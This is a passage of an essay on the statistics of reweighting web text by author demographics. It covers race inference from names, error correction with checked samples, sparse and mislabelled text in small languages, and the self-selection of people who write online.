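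Solving the equations directly can give impossible answers, such as a negative probability, so BIRDiE fits a statistical model that rules these out. McCartan and colleagues tested it on voters in North Carolina, one of the few states that record race at registration. Black voters were 54.6 percentage points more likely than White voters to be registered Democrats. The most popular existing method estimated this gap at 24.1 points, while BIRDiE estimated it at 48.5, removing 80% of the existing method's bias.

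The assumption fails when people treat someone differently because of their surname, or when surnames reveal differences within a race, such as country of origin. It seems even less safe for ages inferred from writing style, because 60-year-olds who write like 25-year-olds would have to hold the same views as other 60-year-olds.

BISG also requires tables of how common each name is in each group, and few countries publish them. *ℓBISG* (2026) offers a version that needs only lists of names associated with each group. This version performed as well as standard BISG on voter files from Florida and North Carolina, and the paper also uses it to predict religious sect in Lebanon. Inferring religion from names could matter for reweighting, because religion often predicts values and authors seldom state theirs.

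### Better labels, worse estimates

*Who Gets Counted?* (Pipal, Wack and Vogel, 2026) is the most thorough test of whether accurate labels lead to accurate estimates. It compares three language models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and the small open model Qwen 2.5 7B) with seven traditional tools that infer race or gender from names.

The main dataset was a sample of 19,998 North Carolina voters: 5,000 each who reported being White, Black or Hispanic, 2,998 who reported being Asian, and 2,000 others. Haiku was right for 89.3% of the voters it labelled, compared with 78.5% for pyethnicity, a neural network trained on American voter files. Haiku scored higher because it skipped the hard names. It labelled only half of the voters in the four main groups, and for the rest it mostly answered "Unknown" or refused to classify people by race, whereas pyethnicity labelled everyone. On the voters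 that Haiku labelled, pyethnicity was right slightly more often (90.0%), and on the half it was most confident about, it was right 94.1% of the time.

Pipal and colleagues then used the labels to estimate two differences between White and Black voters that they could check against the voter file.

| Method | Labels correct | Gap in Democratic registration | Gap in average age |
|---|---|---|---|
| True value | | 52.9 points | 4.3 years |
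| Haiku, hard labels | 89% of those given | 33.8 | 10.3 |
| Pyethnicity, hard labels | 78% | 27.2 | 3.8 |
| Haiku, with pyethnicity filling the blanks | 78% | 26.7 | 4.2 |
| BISG, probabilities | 74% | 22.2 | 1.0 |
| BISG with BIRDiE | 74% | 54.9 | 3.8 |

For party registration, the estimation method mattered more than the quality of the labels. BISG's labels were less accurate than pyethnicity's, but combining them with BIRDiE produced estimates within 2 points of the truth. Hard labels from the tools tested understated the gap between racial groups by 36% to 65%, and weighting by probabilities understated it by 58% to 81%. An analyst weighting a corpus by race would lose at least that share of the correction, because the correction is proportional to the gap.

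Haiku's labels were accurate, yet they more than doubled the age gap, the largest error in that column. Pipal and colleagues knew everyone's race, so they could attribute about 1.6 years of the 6.0-year error to wrong labels and 4.4 to missing ones. The Black voters for whom Haiku answered "Unknown" were 55.0 years old on average, compared with 50.1 for all Black voters, so the ones it labelled were younger than that average. This would happen if distinctive first names were more common among younger Black voters, though the study could not confirm that. Weighting by race cannot correct for the missing labels, because the unlabelled people differ in age from labelled people of the same race.

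Filling the blanks with pyethnicity's labels almost eliminated the error in the age gap. But it made the estimate of the registration gap less accurate than it was with Haiku's labels alone, because it added pyethnicity's mistakes.

Pipal and colleagues also tried using the language models' answers to refine the BISG probabilities. A simple combination raised the share of correct labels from 74.1% to between 77.9% and 79.4% but did not detectably improve the BIRDiE estimates. One likely reason is that the language models and BISG both use the surname, so the combination counts that evidence twice and produces overconfident probabilities.

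A more careful combination, fitted to voters of known race, reached 81.4% accuracy with Gemini's answers, the highest in the study for the full set of voters. But the error of the BIRDiE estimate rose from 2.0 to 6.2 points for the registration gap and from about half a year to about five years for the age gap, increases too large to be chance. Some of the extra accuracy may come from first names, which carry information about age and so could violate BIRDiE's assumption. However, fitting BISG alone to voters of known race also increased the error, so the language models cannot fully explain the increase.

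BIRDiE also made errors, understating the gap by as much as 12 points when its model let party registration vary by county and the probabilities came from surnames alone. Versions of the model disagreed most when the probabilities were least informative. An analyst can check for such disagreement without knowing the truth, although agreement would not prove the estimate right.

The study covers one state and two outcomes, neither of which is a value expressed in text. Its language models are also well behind the current best, and newer ones may refuse less often or make fewer mistakes. Researchers would still need to test the final estimate, because Haiku had the highest accuracy on the voters it labelled but the largest error in the age gap.

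### Checking a sample of authors

The most general remedy is to learn the true traits of some authors and measure how much the classifier's mistakes affect the estimate. *Large Language Models* (2024), a guide for economists, says that validation data and a model of the errors are the only way to deal with a language model's measurement error. Its advice to anyone who can't meet such conditions is "don't". *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* (2023) found that studies in communication research largely ignored the bias from misclassification. In its simulations, corrections based on human-checked data worked even for classifiers that made systematic mistakes.

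One simple correction dates from 2000. Kluger, Lu and colleagues (2025), who call it "predict-then-debias", show how to compute confidence intervals for it in *Prediction-Powered Inference with Imputed Covariates and Nonuniform Sampling*. The analyst computes the estimate three times: on the unchecked authors with inferred labels ($\hat\gamma_{\text{rest}}$), on the checked authors with inferred labels ($\hat\gamma_{\text{checked}}$), and on the checked authors with their true labels ($\hat\theta_{\text{checked}}$). The corrected estimate is

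$$\hat\theta = \hat\gamma_{\text{rest}} + \left(\hat\theta_{\text{checked}} - \hat\gamma_{\text{checked}}\right)$$

In the first example, the inferred labels give an estimate of 58.8% for the unchecked authors. If the estimate for the checked authors is 51% with true labels and 59.5% with inferred ones, the correction is −8.5 points and the corrected estimate is 50.3%. The method requires no assumptions about the errors, so it works equally well in the second example, where it would add about 5 points instead of subtracting 9.

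Accurate labels still help because they make the correction less noisy. If the corpus is very large and the analyst checks 1,000 authors, the corrected estimate in the first example has a standard error of about 1.1 percentage points. An estimate from the checked authors alone would have a standard error of 1.8 points, and would need about 2,700 checked authors to match the corrected estimate's precision.

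Design-based supervised learning works on a similar principle. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* for documents that a language model has coded. They replace each document's code with

$$\tilde y_i = \hat g_i + \frac{R_i}{\pi_i}\,(y_i - \hat g_i)$$

where $\hat g_i$ is the predicted code, $y_i$ is an expert's code, $R_i$ is 1 if an expert read the document and 0 if not, and $\pi_i$ is the probability that the analyst selected it for reading. If experts read 100 of 10,000 documents at random, $\pi_i$ is 0.01, and each mistake they find stands for 100 similar mistakes.

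In a simulation by Egami and colleagues, uncorrected labels with 90% accuracy led to 95% confidence intervals that contained the true value only 40% of the time. In a misinformation-detection task on real data, a model with 78% accuracy misstated the share of documents in a category by 9 points. Their method used 100 checked documents to correct the estimate, which removed the bias and reduced the typical error to 4.3 points. An estimate from the 100 documents alone had a typical error of 5.0 points.

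This method is better suited to coding positions than to inferring traits, because it corrects a predicted outcome, and an author's age is normally an explanatory variable. An analyst can get around this by using whether an author is a young supporter as the outcome, estimating the number of such authors, and repeating this for every other combination of age and position. According to the lecture slides *LLMs for Social Science*, the method also works when the predicted variables are explanatory.

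Both methods require a random sample of authors, or one drawn with known probabilities. This is easy when an expert can check a label by reading the document, since all the documents are available. But an author's true age usually has to come from the author. If the analyst writes to 1,000 randomly chosen bloggers and 300 reply, the analyst no longer knows each blogger's probability of ending up in the checked sample, and those who reply may be easier to classify or hold different views. Relying on people who state their age in a bio has the same drawback. Asking a human coder to guess from the profile avoids the non-response, but then the "true" labels are also guesses, perhaps based on the same misleading clues. With anonymous web pages, it may be impossible to check any author.

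### Working with groups instead of individuals

Weighting requires each group's average position, which an analyst can estimate without deciding who belongs to which group. Quantification is the task of estimating how common each class is in a collection without trying to label each item correctly. *Measuring Fairness Under Unawareness of Sensitive Attributes* (2021) applies it to differences between demographic groups when individuals' traits are unknown.

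In the first example, an analyst would split the authors by position and estimate the age mix of each side. Of the 62 supporters, 46 (74.2%) are labeled "young". Correcting for the error rates gives (0.742 − 0.2) / 0.6, so 90.3% of supporters, or 56 people, are truly young. The same steps give 24 young people among the 38 opponents. Support among the young is therefore 56 out of 80, or 70%.

Estimating each side separately can handle differential error because it makes it easy to use different error rates for supporters and opponents. Measuring those rates still requires a checked sample of each side. The sample doesn't have to match the corpus's mix of ages, as long as it fairly represents young supporters, old supporters, young opponents and old opponents, which is a weaker requirement than a random sample of all authors.

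Wrong labels can be harmless under certain conditions, as Breidt and Opsomer (2008) proved in *Endogenous post-stratification in surveys*, which concerns the US Forest Service's inventory of forests. Field crews visit a sample of sites, and a model fitted to their findings classifies the whole region from satellite images. Statisticians then weight the sites so that each predicted class counts in proportion to its share of the map. This breaks the usual rules of post-stratification, because some sites are in the wrong class and the classes themselves depend on the sample. The estimate still approaches the truth as the sample grows, and in large samples it is as precise as if the classes had been fixed in advance.

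Two features of the forest inventory make this possible. The Forest Service chooses its sites by a known random procedure, so the sampled sites in any predicted class resemble the rest of that class. It also runs the same model on every point of the map, so it compares predicted classes with predicted classes. A reweighting project usually compares predicted groups in the corpus with true groups in a census, and the authors in the corpus are not a random sample.

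Running the classifier on the whole population as well would not correct the estimate. In the first example, it would label half the population "young" and half "old", since the errors cancel out, so the weights and the estimate of 58.8% would stay the same. The estimate would still be wrong because 80% of the people labelled "old" in the population really are old, compared with 50% of those in the corpus. Breidt and Opsomer's result therefore supports using predicted groups to make estimates from a random sample more precise, but not to correct for who writes.

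### Using error rates from another corpus

Because checking authors is difficult, an analyst may want to use error rates from an earlier study, but some of these rates are much safer to reuse than others.

The probability that a label is right depends on the mix of people in the corpus. With the same classifier, the label "old" is right 50% of the time in the first example, where 20% of authors are old, and 80% of the time in an evenly split population. In both cases, the classifier labels 80% of truly old people "old". An analyst should therefore reuse the error rates within each true group and use the new corpus to work out how often each label is right.

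McCartan and colleagues give similar advice for BISG. When the study population differs from the national one, they recommend replacing the national racial shares with the study population's, if known. It may still be reasonable to assume that, within each race, surnames and locations are distributed as they are nationally.

Even a classifier's error rates within a group carry over from one dataset to another only if the group's members leave the same kinds of clues in both. Wyss and Overdorf (2025) point out in *(Un)fair Mistakes on Social Media* that classifiers of age and gender tend to overfit to the type of text they were trained on. Pipal and colleagues saw a large drop in accuracy of this kind with Rethnicity, a name classifier trained on American voter data. It was right about 73.7% of the North Carolina voters but only 55.8% of an international sample of political scientists, which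 deliberately included many hard cases.

Small changes in the input can also matter. Haiku labelled 53.8% of a test group of voters from their full names, but only 31.1% when the prompt also gave their county. An error rate measured with one prompt may therefore be wrong for another, even with the same model and the same people.

If errors depend on views, borrowed error rates have to match for supporters and opponents separately. A rate measured for one question may not hold for another, because the words that make an author seem old in a debate about pensions may be absent from a debate about immigration. Borrowed rates are easiest to defend when the platform, language, period, model and prompt are the same and the classifier relies on names or pictures. If the classifier relies on the text that expresses the value, the analyst needs a checked sample from the corpus itself.

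## Languages and countries with little text

Weighting can't represent a population cell that has no authors in the corpus, and many languages have very little text on the web. Much of that text comes from a few kinds of source. The tools that identify languages and authors also tend to work worst on these languages.

### Text per speaker

In *FineWeb2*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2025) counted the words they could extract from 96 Common Crawl snapshots for each language except English. EleutherAI's *Language Data Visualization* estimates that FineWeb, a companion corpus, contains 11.5 trillion English words. Dividing these counts by the number of native speakers shows that the supply of text per speaker is unequal across languages.

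| Language | Words | Native speakers | Words per speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 11,500 billion | 400 million | 29,000 |
| Danish | 28 billion | 6 million | 4,700 |
| Hindi | 11 billion | 350 million | 32 |
| Gujarati | 0.93 billion | 66 million | 14 |
| Amharic | 0.24 billion | 35 million | 7 |

The speaker counts are round figures, and the ones for Gujarati and Amharic come from Wikipedia via Keenable's *About 1.7 billion people speak a language that gets less than 0.1%*, an automatically generated report. The English figure is somewhat inflated because FineWeb keeps copies of a page from different snapshots, which FineWeb2 removes, and because many people who write English learned it as a second language. Neither problem affects the comparison between Danish and Hindi, in which Danish has 2.5 times as many words of text and about a sixtieth of the speakers.

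Most languages have far less text than Amharic. FineWeb2 covers 1,868 combinations of language and script, but only 203 have at least 10,000 documents. Common Crawl acknowledges that its data has always favoured English.

*mT5* (2020) lists 2.733 trillion English tokens and 0.3 billion Javanese tokens in mC4, the corpus behind Google's mT5 model, a ratio of about 9,000 to one. The Javanese count is sometimes wrongly given as 600,000 tokens, which would make the ratio 4.5 million to one, but 600,000 is the number of Javanese pages.

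Developers already reweight languages to some extent. English makes up 46% of mC4's pages but only 5.67% of mT5's training data, while Javanese rises from 0.009% of pages to about 0.4% of training data. Sampling the same 600,000 Javanese pages more often makes the model better at Javanese but adds no new writers.

### A hundred authors for 5% of the world

Suppose a corpus has a million authors, and 100 of them live in a country with 5% of the world's population. Each of the 100 gets a weight of 500 (0.05 / 0.0001), while everyone else gets about 0.95. By Kish's formula, the effective sample size falls from a million to about 39,000.

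That is still enough for a world figure, with a 95% margin of error of at most half a percentage point. The country's own figure has a margin of about 10 percentage points because it rests on only 100 authors. Those 100 authors also account for 96% of the random error in the world figure. Another 100 authors from this country would nearly double the effective sample size, whereas nine million more from other countries would raise it only to about 40,000.

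The margins cover only random error. If the 100 authors are mostly urban graduates whose support for some statement is 20 points higher than their compatriots', they shift the raw world average by 0.002 points and the weighted average by 1 point, which is twice the margin of error.

Leaving the weights alone can also cause error. If people in this country are really 40 points less supportive than people elsewhere, the raw average is about 2 points too high, and weighting halves that error. In general, weighting this country up helps if its authors differ from their compatriots by less than those compatriots differ from the rest of the world. It increases the error if the country's few authors hold unusual views but its people are much like everyone else.

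### Borrowing from the neighbours

Partial pooling can reduce this random error. Suppose a country has only 10 authors, 2 of whom support the statement, in a region where support averages 60%. If $k$ is 40, the pooled estimate is

$$\frac{10 \times 0.2 + 40 \times 0.6}{50} = 0.52$$

Four fifths of the weight is on the regional average, so this is mostly an estimate of what the neighbours think.

The pooled estimate may still be the best guess available, since 2 supporters out of 10 is weak evidence. But a $k$ of 40 implies that countries in the region typically differ from its average by only about 8 points. (The variance within a country is about 0.24, and dividing by 40 gives a variance between countries of 0.006.) The analyst has to estimate that spread mainly from countries with plenty of text, and a country with almost none is probably poorer or more rural than those countries. If its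 true support is 20%, the pooled estimate is 32 points too high. The model's margin of error would be about 14 points, far too small to include the true value.

A shared language is not always a good reason to pool two countries. *Multilingual != Multicultural* (Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale, 2025) used the World Values Survey and its European sister survey to measure support for a range of positions in several countries. Most correlations between countries were between 0.7 and 0.95, so a position that is popular in one tends to be popular in another. Portugal and Brazil still had distinct patterns of values, though they share a language. Even a perfect correlation would not justify pooling, since every position could still have 20 points less support in one country than in the other.

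The only real check on pooling is to hide countries whose survey results are known and see how well the model predicts them.

### Pages in the wrong language

An analyst has to find a language's pages before counting its authors. Corpus builders identify the language of a page with automatic detectors, each limited to a fixed list of languages. The detector that Common Crawl uses for its statistics can identify 160 languages, so it has no correct label for a page in any other language.

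Rare languages are hard to detect because even a very accurate detector makes some mistakes on common ones. Suppose a language with a billion pages has a small relative with 100,000, and a detector recognises 95% of the small language's pages and mistakes 0.1% of the large language's pages for it. The detector labels 1,095,000 pages as the small language, and 91% of them are really in the large one.

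Penedo and colleagues report such contamination in practice, with text from a related major language sometimes making up more than 90% of a small language's corpus. To look for it, they listed words common in each language but rare in others, then measured the share of documents that contained none of them. The share exceeded 10% for about a third of some 1,900 languages. They removed most such documents, but some errors evidently remain. FineWeb2 has 506 million words labelled as Middle High German, which died out about 500 years ago. That is twice as many as it has for Amharic and puts Middle High German among its 80 largest languages, but most of those words are probably mislabelled.

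In a weighted estimate, these pages get the large weight assigned to the small language, but they express the values of people who speak the large one. The result resembles pooling with a neighbour, except that the analyst did not choose to pool and has no formula for calculating how much pooling occurred.

Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues (2026), in *CommonLID*, measured how well language detectors handle web text. Volunteers, mostly language technology researchers, marked text in languages they knew, producing 373,230 labelled lines in 109 languages. Eight detectors had average F1 scores between 43.5 and 79.3 out of 100, counting only the languages each one covers. GlotLID, which Penedo and colleagues used, scored 68.6. It scored 96.5 on a standard set of professionally translated sentences, so tests on clean text greatly overstate how well it does on the web. Even 68.6 may be too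 high, because the volunteers worked on pages that existing detectors had already assigned to their languages.

Ortiz Suarez and colleagues note that a 2022 audit by Kreutzer and colleagues had already found wrong labels in many large multilingual datasets.

Keeping only pages that a language detector labels with high confidence reduces contamination but can discard genuine text. For Swahili, Penedo and colleagues got the best results by dropping almost 65% of the pages labelled as Swahili. Detectors are also less accurate on social media posts and non-standard varieties, even in English. A strict cut-off therefore probably removes text by people who write in dialect or mix languages, and their values may differ from those of people who write the standard form.

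### Scripture, state media and translations

Correctly labelled text in a small language may still reveal little about its speakers. In 70% of FineWeb2's combinations of language and script, more than half the documents come from Bible or Wikipedia sites, mostly Bible sites. This is partly because the Bible is often the only clean text available to train a language detector, which then recognises scripture better than other text.

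Bible translations express views on obedience, marriage and punishment, but the Bible's authors died about two thousand years ago. An average over documents counts these translations like any other text, but an average over living authors should exclude them. Excluding them would leave almost no text in many languages.

News from state-funded outlets is another large source. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, matched FineWeb2's pages to a database of state media. State media here includes independent public broadcasters, such as the BBC, as well as outlets under government control.

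| Language | Pages from state media | Share of those from controlled outlets |
|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 17.8% | 58.5% |
| Belarusian | 7.8% | 59.9% |
| Hausa | 7.0% | 2.7% |
| Khmer | 6.8% | 85.1% |
| Māori | 6.8% | 0% |

The figures for Russian and Chinese are only 1.0% and 0.2%, even though both languages have very large state outlets, because they also have much more text from other sources. The government that controls an outlet may not be the speakers' own. Li and colleagues count American government broadcasters such as Radio Free Asia as government-controlled, following the database's 2025 ratings, and most of the Hausa pages probably come from foreign services such as the BBC's.

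An analyst can identify most scripture and state media by web address and remove them. Translated pages are harder to spot. If a company in Ohio translates its website into Amharic, any values on the page are those of someone in Ohio.

*WWW State of Multilingualism*, from OBDILCI, an observatory that studies languages online, estimates that 15% of websites are multilingual, with an average of five languages each. On average, 100 websites would therefore have 160 language versions, 60 of which are additional versions of a site that also exists in another language. Among the million most-visited sites, 33.7% are multilingual, with an average of seven languages each, so about two thirds of the versions are additional ones. Not all of these are translations, and people rather than machines made some of them. But Thompson and colleagues argued in 2024 that machine translation accounts for a large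 fraction of all web text in languages with few resources.

If 40% of a language's pages are translations from English, and support for a statement is 70% in the translations and 30% in the original pages, average support is 46%. That is 16 points higher than in the original pages, and as with AI-generated pages, demographic weights won't remove the difference.

### Weaker guesses about authors

Wang and colleagues' M3 classifier, which infers traits from Twitter profiles, varies widely in accuracy by language. Its F1 score for age ranged from 0.28 for Bosnian to 0.73 for Slovenian and Welsh. All three are small languages, and Bosnian and Slovenian are closely related, so a shortage of text can't be the whole explanation. Some of the spread is surely due to chance, because the test set averaged only about 150 profiles per language.

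M3's 32 languages are all common in Europe, so these results don't cover the places with the least text. Wang and colleagues wrote phrases that identified a user's age or gender in only five languages: English, Spanish, French, German and Swedish. For the rest, M3 relied on the translated bios and machine-made labels described earlier. Without these substitutes, its scores on the multilingual test fell from 0.425 to 0.325 for age and from 0.898 to 0.660 for telling organisations from people. Both substitutes are harder to use where bilingual dictionaries are poor and few people have public profiles.

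Newer language models infer more from a profile, but the GPT-5 test described earlier covered only American users. Indirect evidence suggests that such models are weaker in small languages. When Ortiz Suarez and colleagues asked GPT-5 to identify the language of a text, it scored 91.8 on 76 widely supported languages, close to GlotLID's 93.5, but only 66.6 on African languages, compared with GlotLID's 90.6. A model that can't tell which language a text is in is unlikely to judge its author's age or the position it takes correctly. GPT-5 dates from 2025 and its successors are probably better, but an analyst should test them in the language concerned before relying on them.

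This kind of test needs authors of known age, and a country with 100 authors has few to set aside for it. Using error rates measured in a language with more text is risky for the reasons given in the previous section.

### Speakers abroad and second languages

The World Values Survey samples a country's residents, but people who write in that country's language may live elsewhere. Emigrants may also be easier to find online than people who stayed.

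Suppose 30 of a country's 100 apparent authors have emigrated. If 70% of the emigrants and 40% of the residents support a statement, the estimate is 49%, which is 9 points too high. The margin of error from having only 100 authors is about the same size, but collecting more authors in the same way would not reduce the 9-point error.

Many residents write in a language other than the local one. A corpus of Swahili leaves out Kenyans' blogs in English, just as a corpus of Belarusian leaves out Belarusians' posts in Russian. People who do write in the local language may have chosen it for reasons connected with their values, such as national pride or religious work.

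It is therefore better to define cells by country than by language, and to include everything residents write. This requires evidence of where each author lives, which is harder to get than a language label. A country's cell can also fill with people who write well in English, who are likely to have more education than their neighbours. If a census records home language, the analyst can weight on that too, but only if the corpus includes some speakers of each language and they can be identified by something other than the language of their posts.

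Most Arabic writing uses a standard form common to all Arab countries, making the author's country harder to identify than it would be from a dialect. FineWeb2 has 33 billion words of Standard Arabic, compared with 0.8 billion of Moroccan Arabic and 0.3 billion of Egyptian. Even native speakers often disagree about which kind of Arabic a line is written in. In the raw CommonLID data, 2,043 lines had received two different labels, and for 1,218 of these, both labels were kinds of Arabic.

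### When to report no estimate

An analyst can set a minimum number of authors for a country before looking at the results. With equal weights and correct labels, a margin of error of 10 percentage points requires about 100 authors, and a margin of 5 points requires about 385. Uneven weights within the country raise both numbers.

If pooling puts more than half of the weight on the regional average, publishing the result as a regional estimate is more honest. In the example with $k = 40$, a country would need more than 40 authors to get its own estimate. Even that threshold is lenient, because the margin of error with 40 authors is about 15 points.

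A count of authors means little if the pages are the wrong kind. Someone who knows the language should read a random sample of perhaps 100 pages and count how many are in that language, how many of those were originally written in it, and how many of those were written by an individual who seems to live in the country. If the shares are 60%, 30% and 50%, only 9% of the pages are usable, and an analyst who expected 1,000 authors may have about 90.

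For some countries, a survey makes reweighting text unnecessary. A random sample of 1,200 people has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points and includes people who never write online. Text from 100 authors might reveal a sudden change since the last survey, but only a very large one.

Asking a language model to simulate the answers of people in the country is not a good substitute. Rystrøm and colleagues tried this in Danish, Dutch, English and Portuguese, with models from 2024 and earlier. For Google's Gemma models, better performance in a language was associated with answers closer to local survey results, but this was not true for OpenAI's models. Newer models may do better, but they have little to learn from when a country has little text.

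Dropping a country that has no estimate and rescaling the other weights amounts to assuming that its people hold the same views as everyone else. Reporting a range avoids this assumption. Suppose support for a view is 52% in the 95% of the world's population that the corpus covers adequately. Support in the remaining 5% could be anywhere from 0% to 100%, so the world figure is between 49.4% and 54.4%. If a survey from a few years ago makes it reasonable to assume that support there is between 20% and 80%, the range narrows to 50.4% to 53.4%.

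The range widens quickly as more people go uncounted. Keenable estimates that 1.7 billion people are native speakers of languages that each make up less than 0.1% of the pages in a 2026 Common Crawl snapshot. The estimate is rough because Keenable found sources for the speaker counts of only 7 of the 122 languages. If the estimate is about right and an analyst had no usable text from any of these people, the range for the world would be about 20 points wide. In practice it would be narrower, since many of them also write in larger languages.

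## People who write and people who stay silent

Within a cell, the people who write may hold different values from the people who don't, so ignorability can fail even when the labels are correct and there are plenty of authors. Researchers can't detect this from the corpus, because it contains nothing from the people who stayed silent.

### Selection inside a cell

Suppose a cell contains 10,000 people, half of whom support a statement. If 2% of supporters and 1% of opponents write about it publicly, the corpus has 100 supporters and 50 opponents, so support among the authors is 67%. Changing the cell's weight doesn't change this percentage, because all authors in the cell get the same weight.

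Collecting more text doesn't help either. If the cell had 10 million people and the same writing rates, the corpus would have 150,000 authors. The margin of error would be about a quarter of a percentage point, but support among them would still be 67%.

The size of the error depends on the writing ratio $r$, which is the rate at which supporters write divided by the rate at which opponents do. If $p$ is true support in the cell and $t$ is support in the text, then

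$$\frac{t}{1-t} = r \times \frac{p}{1-p}$$

Here $r$ is 2, so even odds become odds of two to one. The error in the weighted estimate for the whole population is the average of the cells' errors, weighted by population share. These errors cancel only if supporters write more in some cells and opponents write more in others.

### Meng's identity

The statistician Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derived an exact formula for this kind of error. Let $R_j$ be 1 if person $j$ writes and 0 if not, let $v_j$ be that person's position, and let $f$ be the share of people who write. The average among writers is $\mathbb{E}[Rv]/\mathbb{E}[R]$, where the expectations are averages over everyone. Subtracting the average for everyone gives

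$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[Rv]}{\mathbb{E}[R]} - \mathbb{E}[v] = \frac{\mathbb{E}[Rv] - \mathbb{E}[R]\,\mathbb{E}[v]}{\mathbb{E}[R]} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(R, v)}{f}$$

A covariance is a correlation $\rho$ multiplied by two standard deviations. Since $R$ is either 0 or 1, its standard deviation is $\sqrt{f(1-f)}$. If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of people's positions, then

$$\text{error} = \rho \times \sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}} \times \sigma$$

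In the example, 1.5% of people write, so the middle term is 8.1, and $\sigma$ is 0.5. A correlation between writing and opinion of only 0.041, which most researchers would dismiss, is therefore enough to produce the 17-point error (0.041 × 8.1 × 0.5 = 0.17).

The formula also gives the size of an equally accurate random sample, about $f / ((1-f)\rho^2)$. In the example this is nine people, whether the corpus has 150 authors or 150,000. Meng applied the same reasoning to a large survey about the 2016 US presidential election, in which people's willingness to say they would vote for Donald Trump had a correlation of about −0.005 with actually planning to. With a correlation of that size, answers from 1% of eligible voters, or 2.3 million people, are about as accurate as a random sample of 400.

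A low correlation does not by itself show that the text represents the population, because the correlation also depends on how many people write. If a corpus builder collected text from only a random tenth of the writers, the correlation would fall to 0.013, but support in the text would still be 67%. The writing ratio would still be 2, so it is easier to compare between corpora than the correlation is.

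Weighting replaces $\rho$ in the formula with the correlation between opinion and each person's weight (0 for those who don't write). It also increases the middle term, because uneven weights reduce the effective sample size. Weighting therefore reduces the error only if it shrinks the correlation by a larger factor than it increases the middle term. Meng doubts that it can ever make a very large, self-selected dataset as good as a random sample of the same size, because nobody knows the true chance that each person ends up in the data.

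### A survey of 250,000 people

Vaccination is a rare case where survey results can be checked against official records. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three American surveys with counts of first COVID-19 doses from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC).

| Survey | Typical responses | Main weighting traits | Overestimate, May 2021 |
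|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi-Facebook | 250,000 a week | Age, gender, state | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | 75,000 a wave | Age, sex, state, education, race | 14 points |
| Axios-Ipsos | 1,000 a wave | Age, gender, education, race, income and others | 4 points |

The Facebook survey did not weight on education or race, which explains part of its error. The Household Pulse survey weighted on both and still overestimated vaccination by 14 percentage points, so people who answered it were probably more likely to be vaccinated than others of the same age, sex, race and education. In April 2021, the Facebook survey's estimate was no more accurate than one from a random sample of fewer than 10 people.

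Weighting also explains little of the smallest survey's success. When Bradley and colleagues reweighted one wave of it using only age and gender, it overestimated vaccination by 2 points, while the Facebook survey at that time overestimated it by 11. The way the surveys recruited people mattered more. Ipsos recruits its panel by post from a list of addresses and gives internet access to people who have none, whereas the Facebook survey invited people already using Facebook. *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands* (2023) found a similar pattern in India, where a Facebook-recruited survey with a median of 25,000 responses was less accurate on vaccination than a designed survey with 2,700.

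Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021), in *Big data, big problems*, defended the Facebook survey, which their group ran. They agreed that it overestimated vaccination, but pointed out that Meng's formula attributes every error to selection, when some respondents may have misreported. They also argued that the survey's purpose was to track trends and compare places. By early May, its ranking of the states correlated at 0.8 with the CDC's. Even in late March, when the ranking was poor, a random sample would have needed nearly 4,000 people to do as well.

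This is a good defence of rankings, but not of estimates of how much something changed. The survey's error grew from a few points in January to 17 points in May, so it exaggerated the rise. A text corpus could likewise rank countries correctly on attitudes to divorce if their writing ratios are similar, but still overstate support in all of them.

### Why some opinions produce more text

Strength of feeling is probably the most general reason why some people write and others stay silent. Suppose 70% of people mildly support a policy, 30% strongly oppose it, and the opponents write about it three times as often as the supporters. Supporters then write only 44% of the texts, although they are 70% of the population.

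Fear of disapproval can have the same effect. Zhao, Yang and Bernstein (2025), in *Mapping the Spiral of Silence*, asked members of 12 political communities on Reddit how likely they were to post their views on topics such as abortion and affirmative action. They said they would probably post in 47.2% of answers when they thought most of the community agreed with them, and in 27.9% when they thought it did not. The final sample had only 58 people, who gave 439 answers about hypothetical posts.

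Zhao and colleagues also compared the links shared on r/politics, a very large community, with a survey of its active members. Liberal sources accounted for 74.4% of the links, but 58.6% of the members were liberal. If liberals posted at the majority's rate and everyone else at the minority's, the liberal share would rise from 58.6% to about 71%. Self-silencing could therefore account for most of the gap, but so could a few prolific posters.

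Moderators in the 12 communities removed between 16.0% and 41.5% of submissions. People were less willing to post minority views in communities that removed more, so moderation may affect the corpus both by removing posts and by discouraging people from posting minority views. Zhao and colleagues did not measure whether moderators removed minority views more often than other views.

Demographic weights would probably correct little of the difference between people who write and people who stay silent. Oswald, Schulz and Lorenz-Spreen (2025), in *Disentangling participation in online political discussions with a collective field experiment*, recruited 520 Americans to six private Reddit communities and asked them to discuss 20 political issues over four weeks. About a third never commented. No demographic trait significantly predicted who stayed silent, but people who found the discussion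 toxic or disrespectful were more likely to stay silent. Among those who did comment, men and people with more interest in politics wrote more. The participants had all responded to an advertisement for a study of political discussion, so the results may understate how much demographics matter in the wider population.

Among participants who commented at all, those who felt further from the group's views wrote more, which complicates the idea that people in the minority fall silent. The direction of the bias may therefore differ between communities, and an analyst shouldn't assume that text always overrepresents the majority.

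The next losses happen when a crawler collects the pages. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) examined 3,668 news outlets and found that 58.0% of politically neutral outlets asked OpenAI's crawler not to collect their pages, compared with 19.6% of left-leaning and 4.1% of right-leaning ones. If left- and right-leaning outlets published equal numbers of pages, a crawler that obeyed these requests would collect 1.19 right-leaning pages for every left-leaning one. Quality filters then favour some writers over others, as the study of American school newspapers showed.

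The ratios at successive steps multiply, so three modest differences are enough to produce the 17-point error. If supporters are 1.5 times as likely as opponents to write, their posts are 1.2 times as likely to survive moderation, and their pages are 1.1 times as likely to get through the crawler and filters, the overall ratio is 1.98.

People also adjust what they write to suit their readers. Oswald and colleagues cite the economist Timur Kuran's theory that public speech depends on a person's stake in the issue, the effect on their reputation, and their need to express what they really think. In their experiment, participants whose earlier comments had received more upvotes later commented more. If people learn to write what their readers reward, the text can misrepresent even the people who wrote it. Meng's formula doesn't cover this error because it assumes each recorded position is what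 the person really thinks.

### Weighting on political interest or past vote

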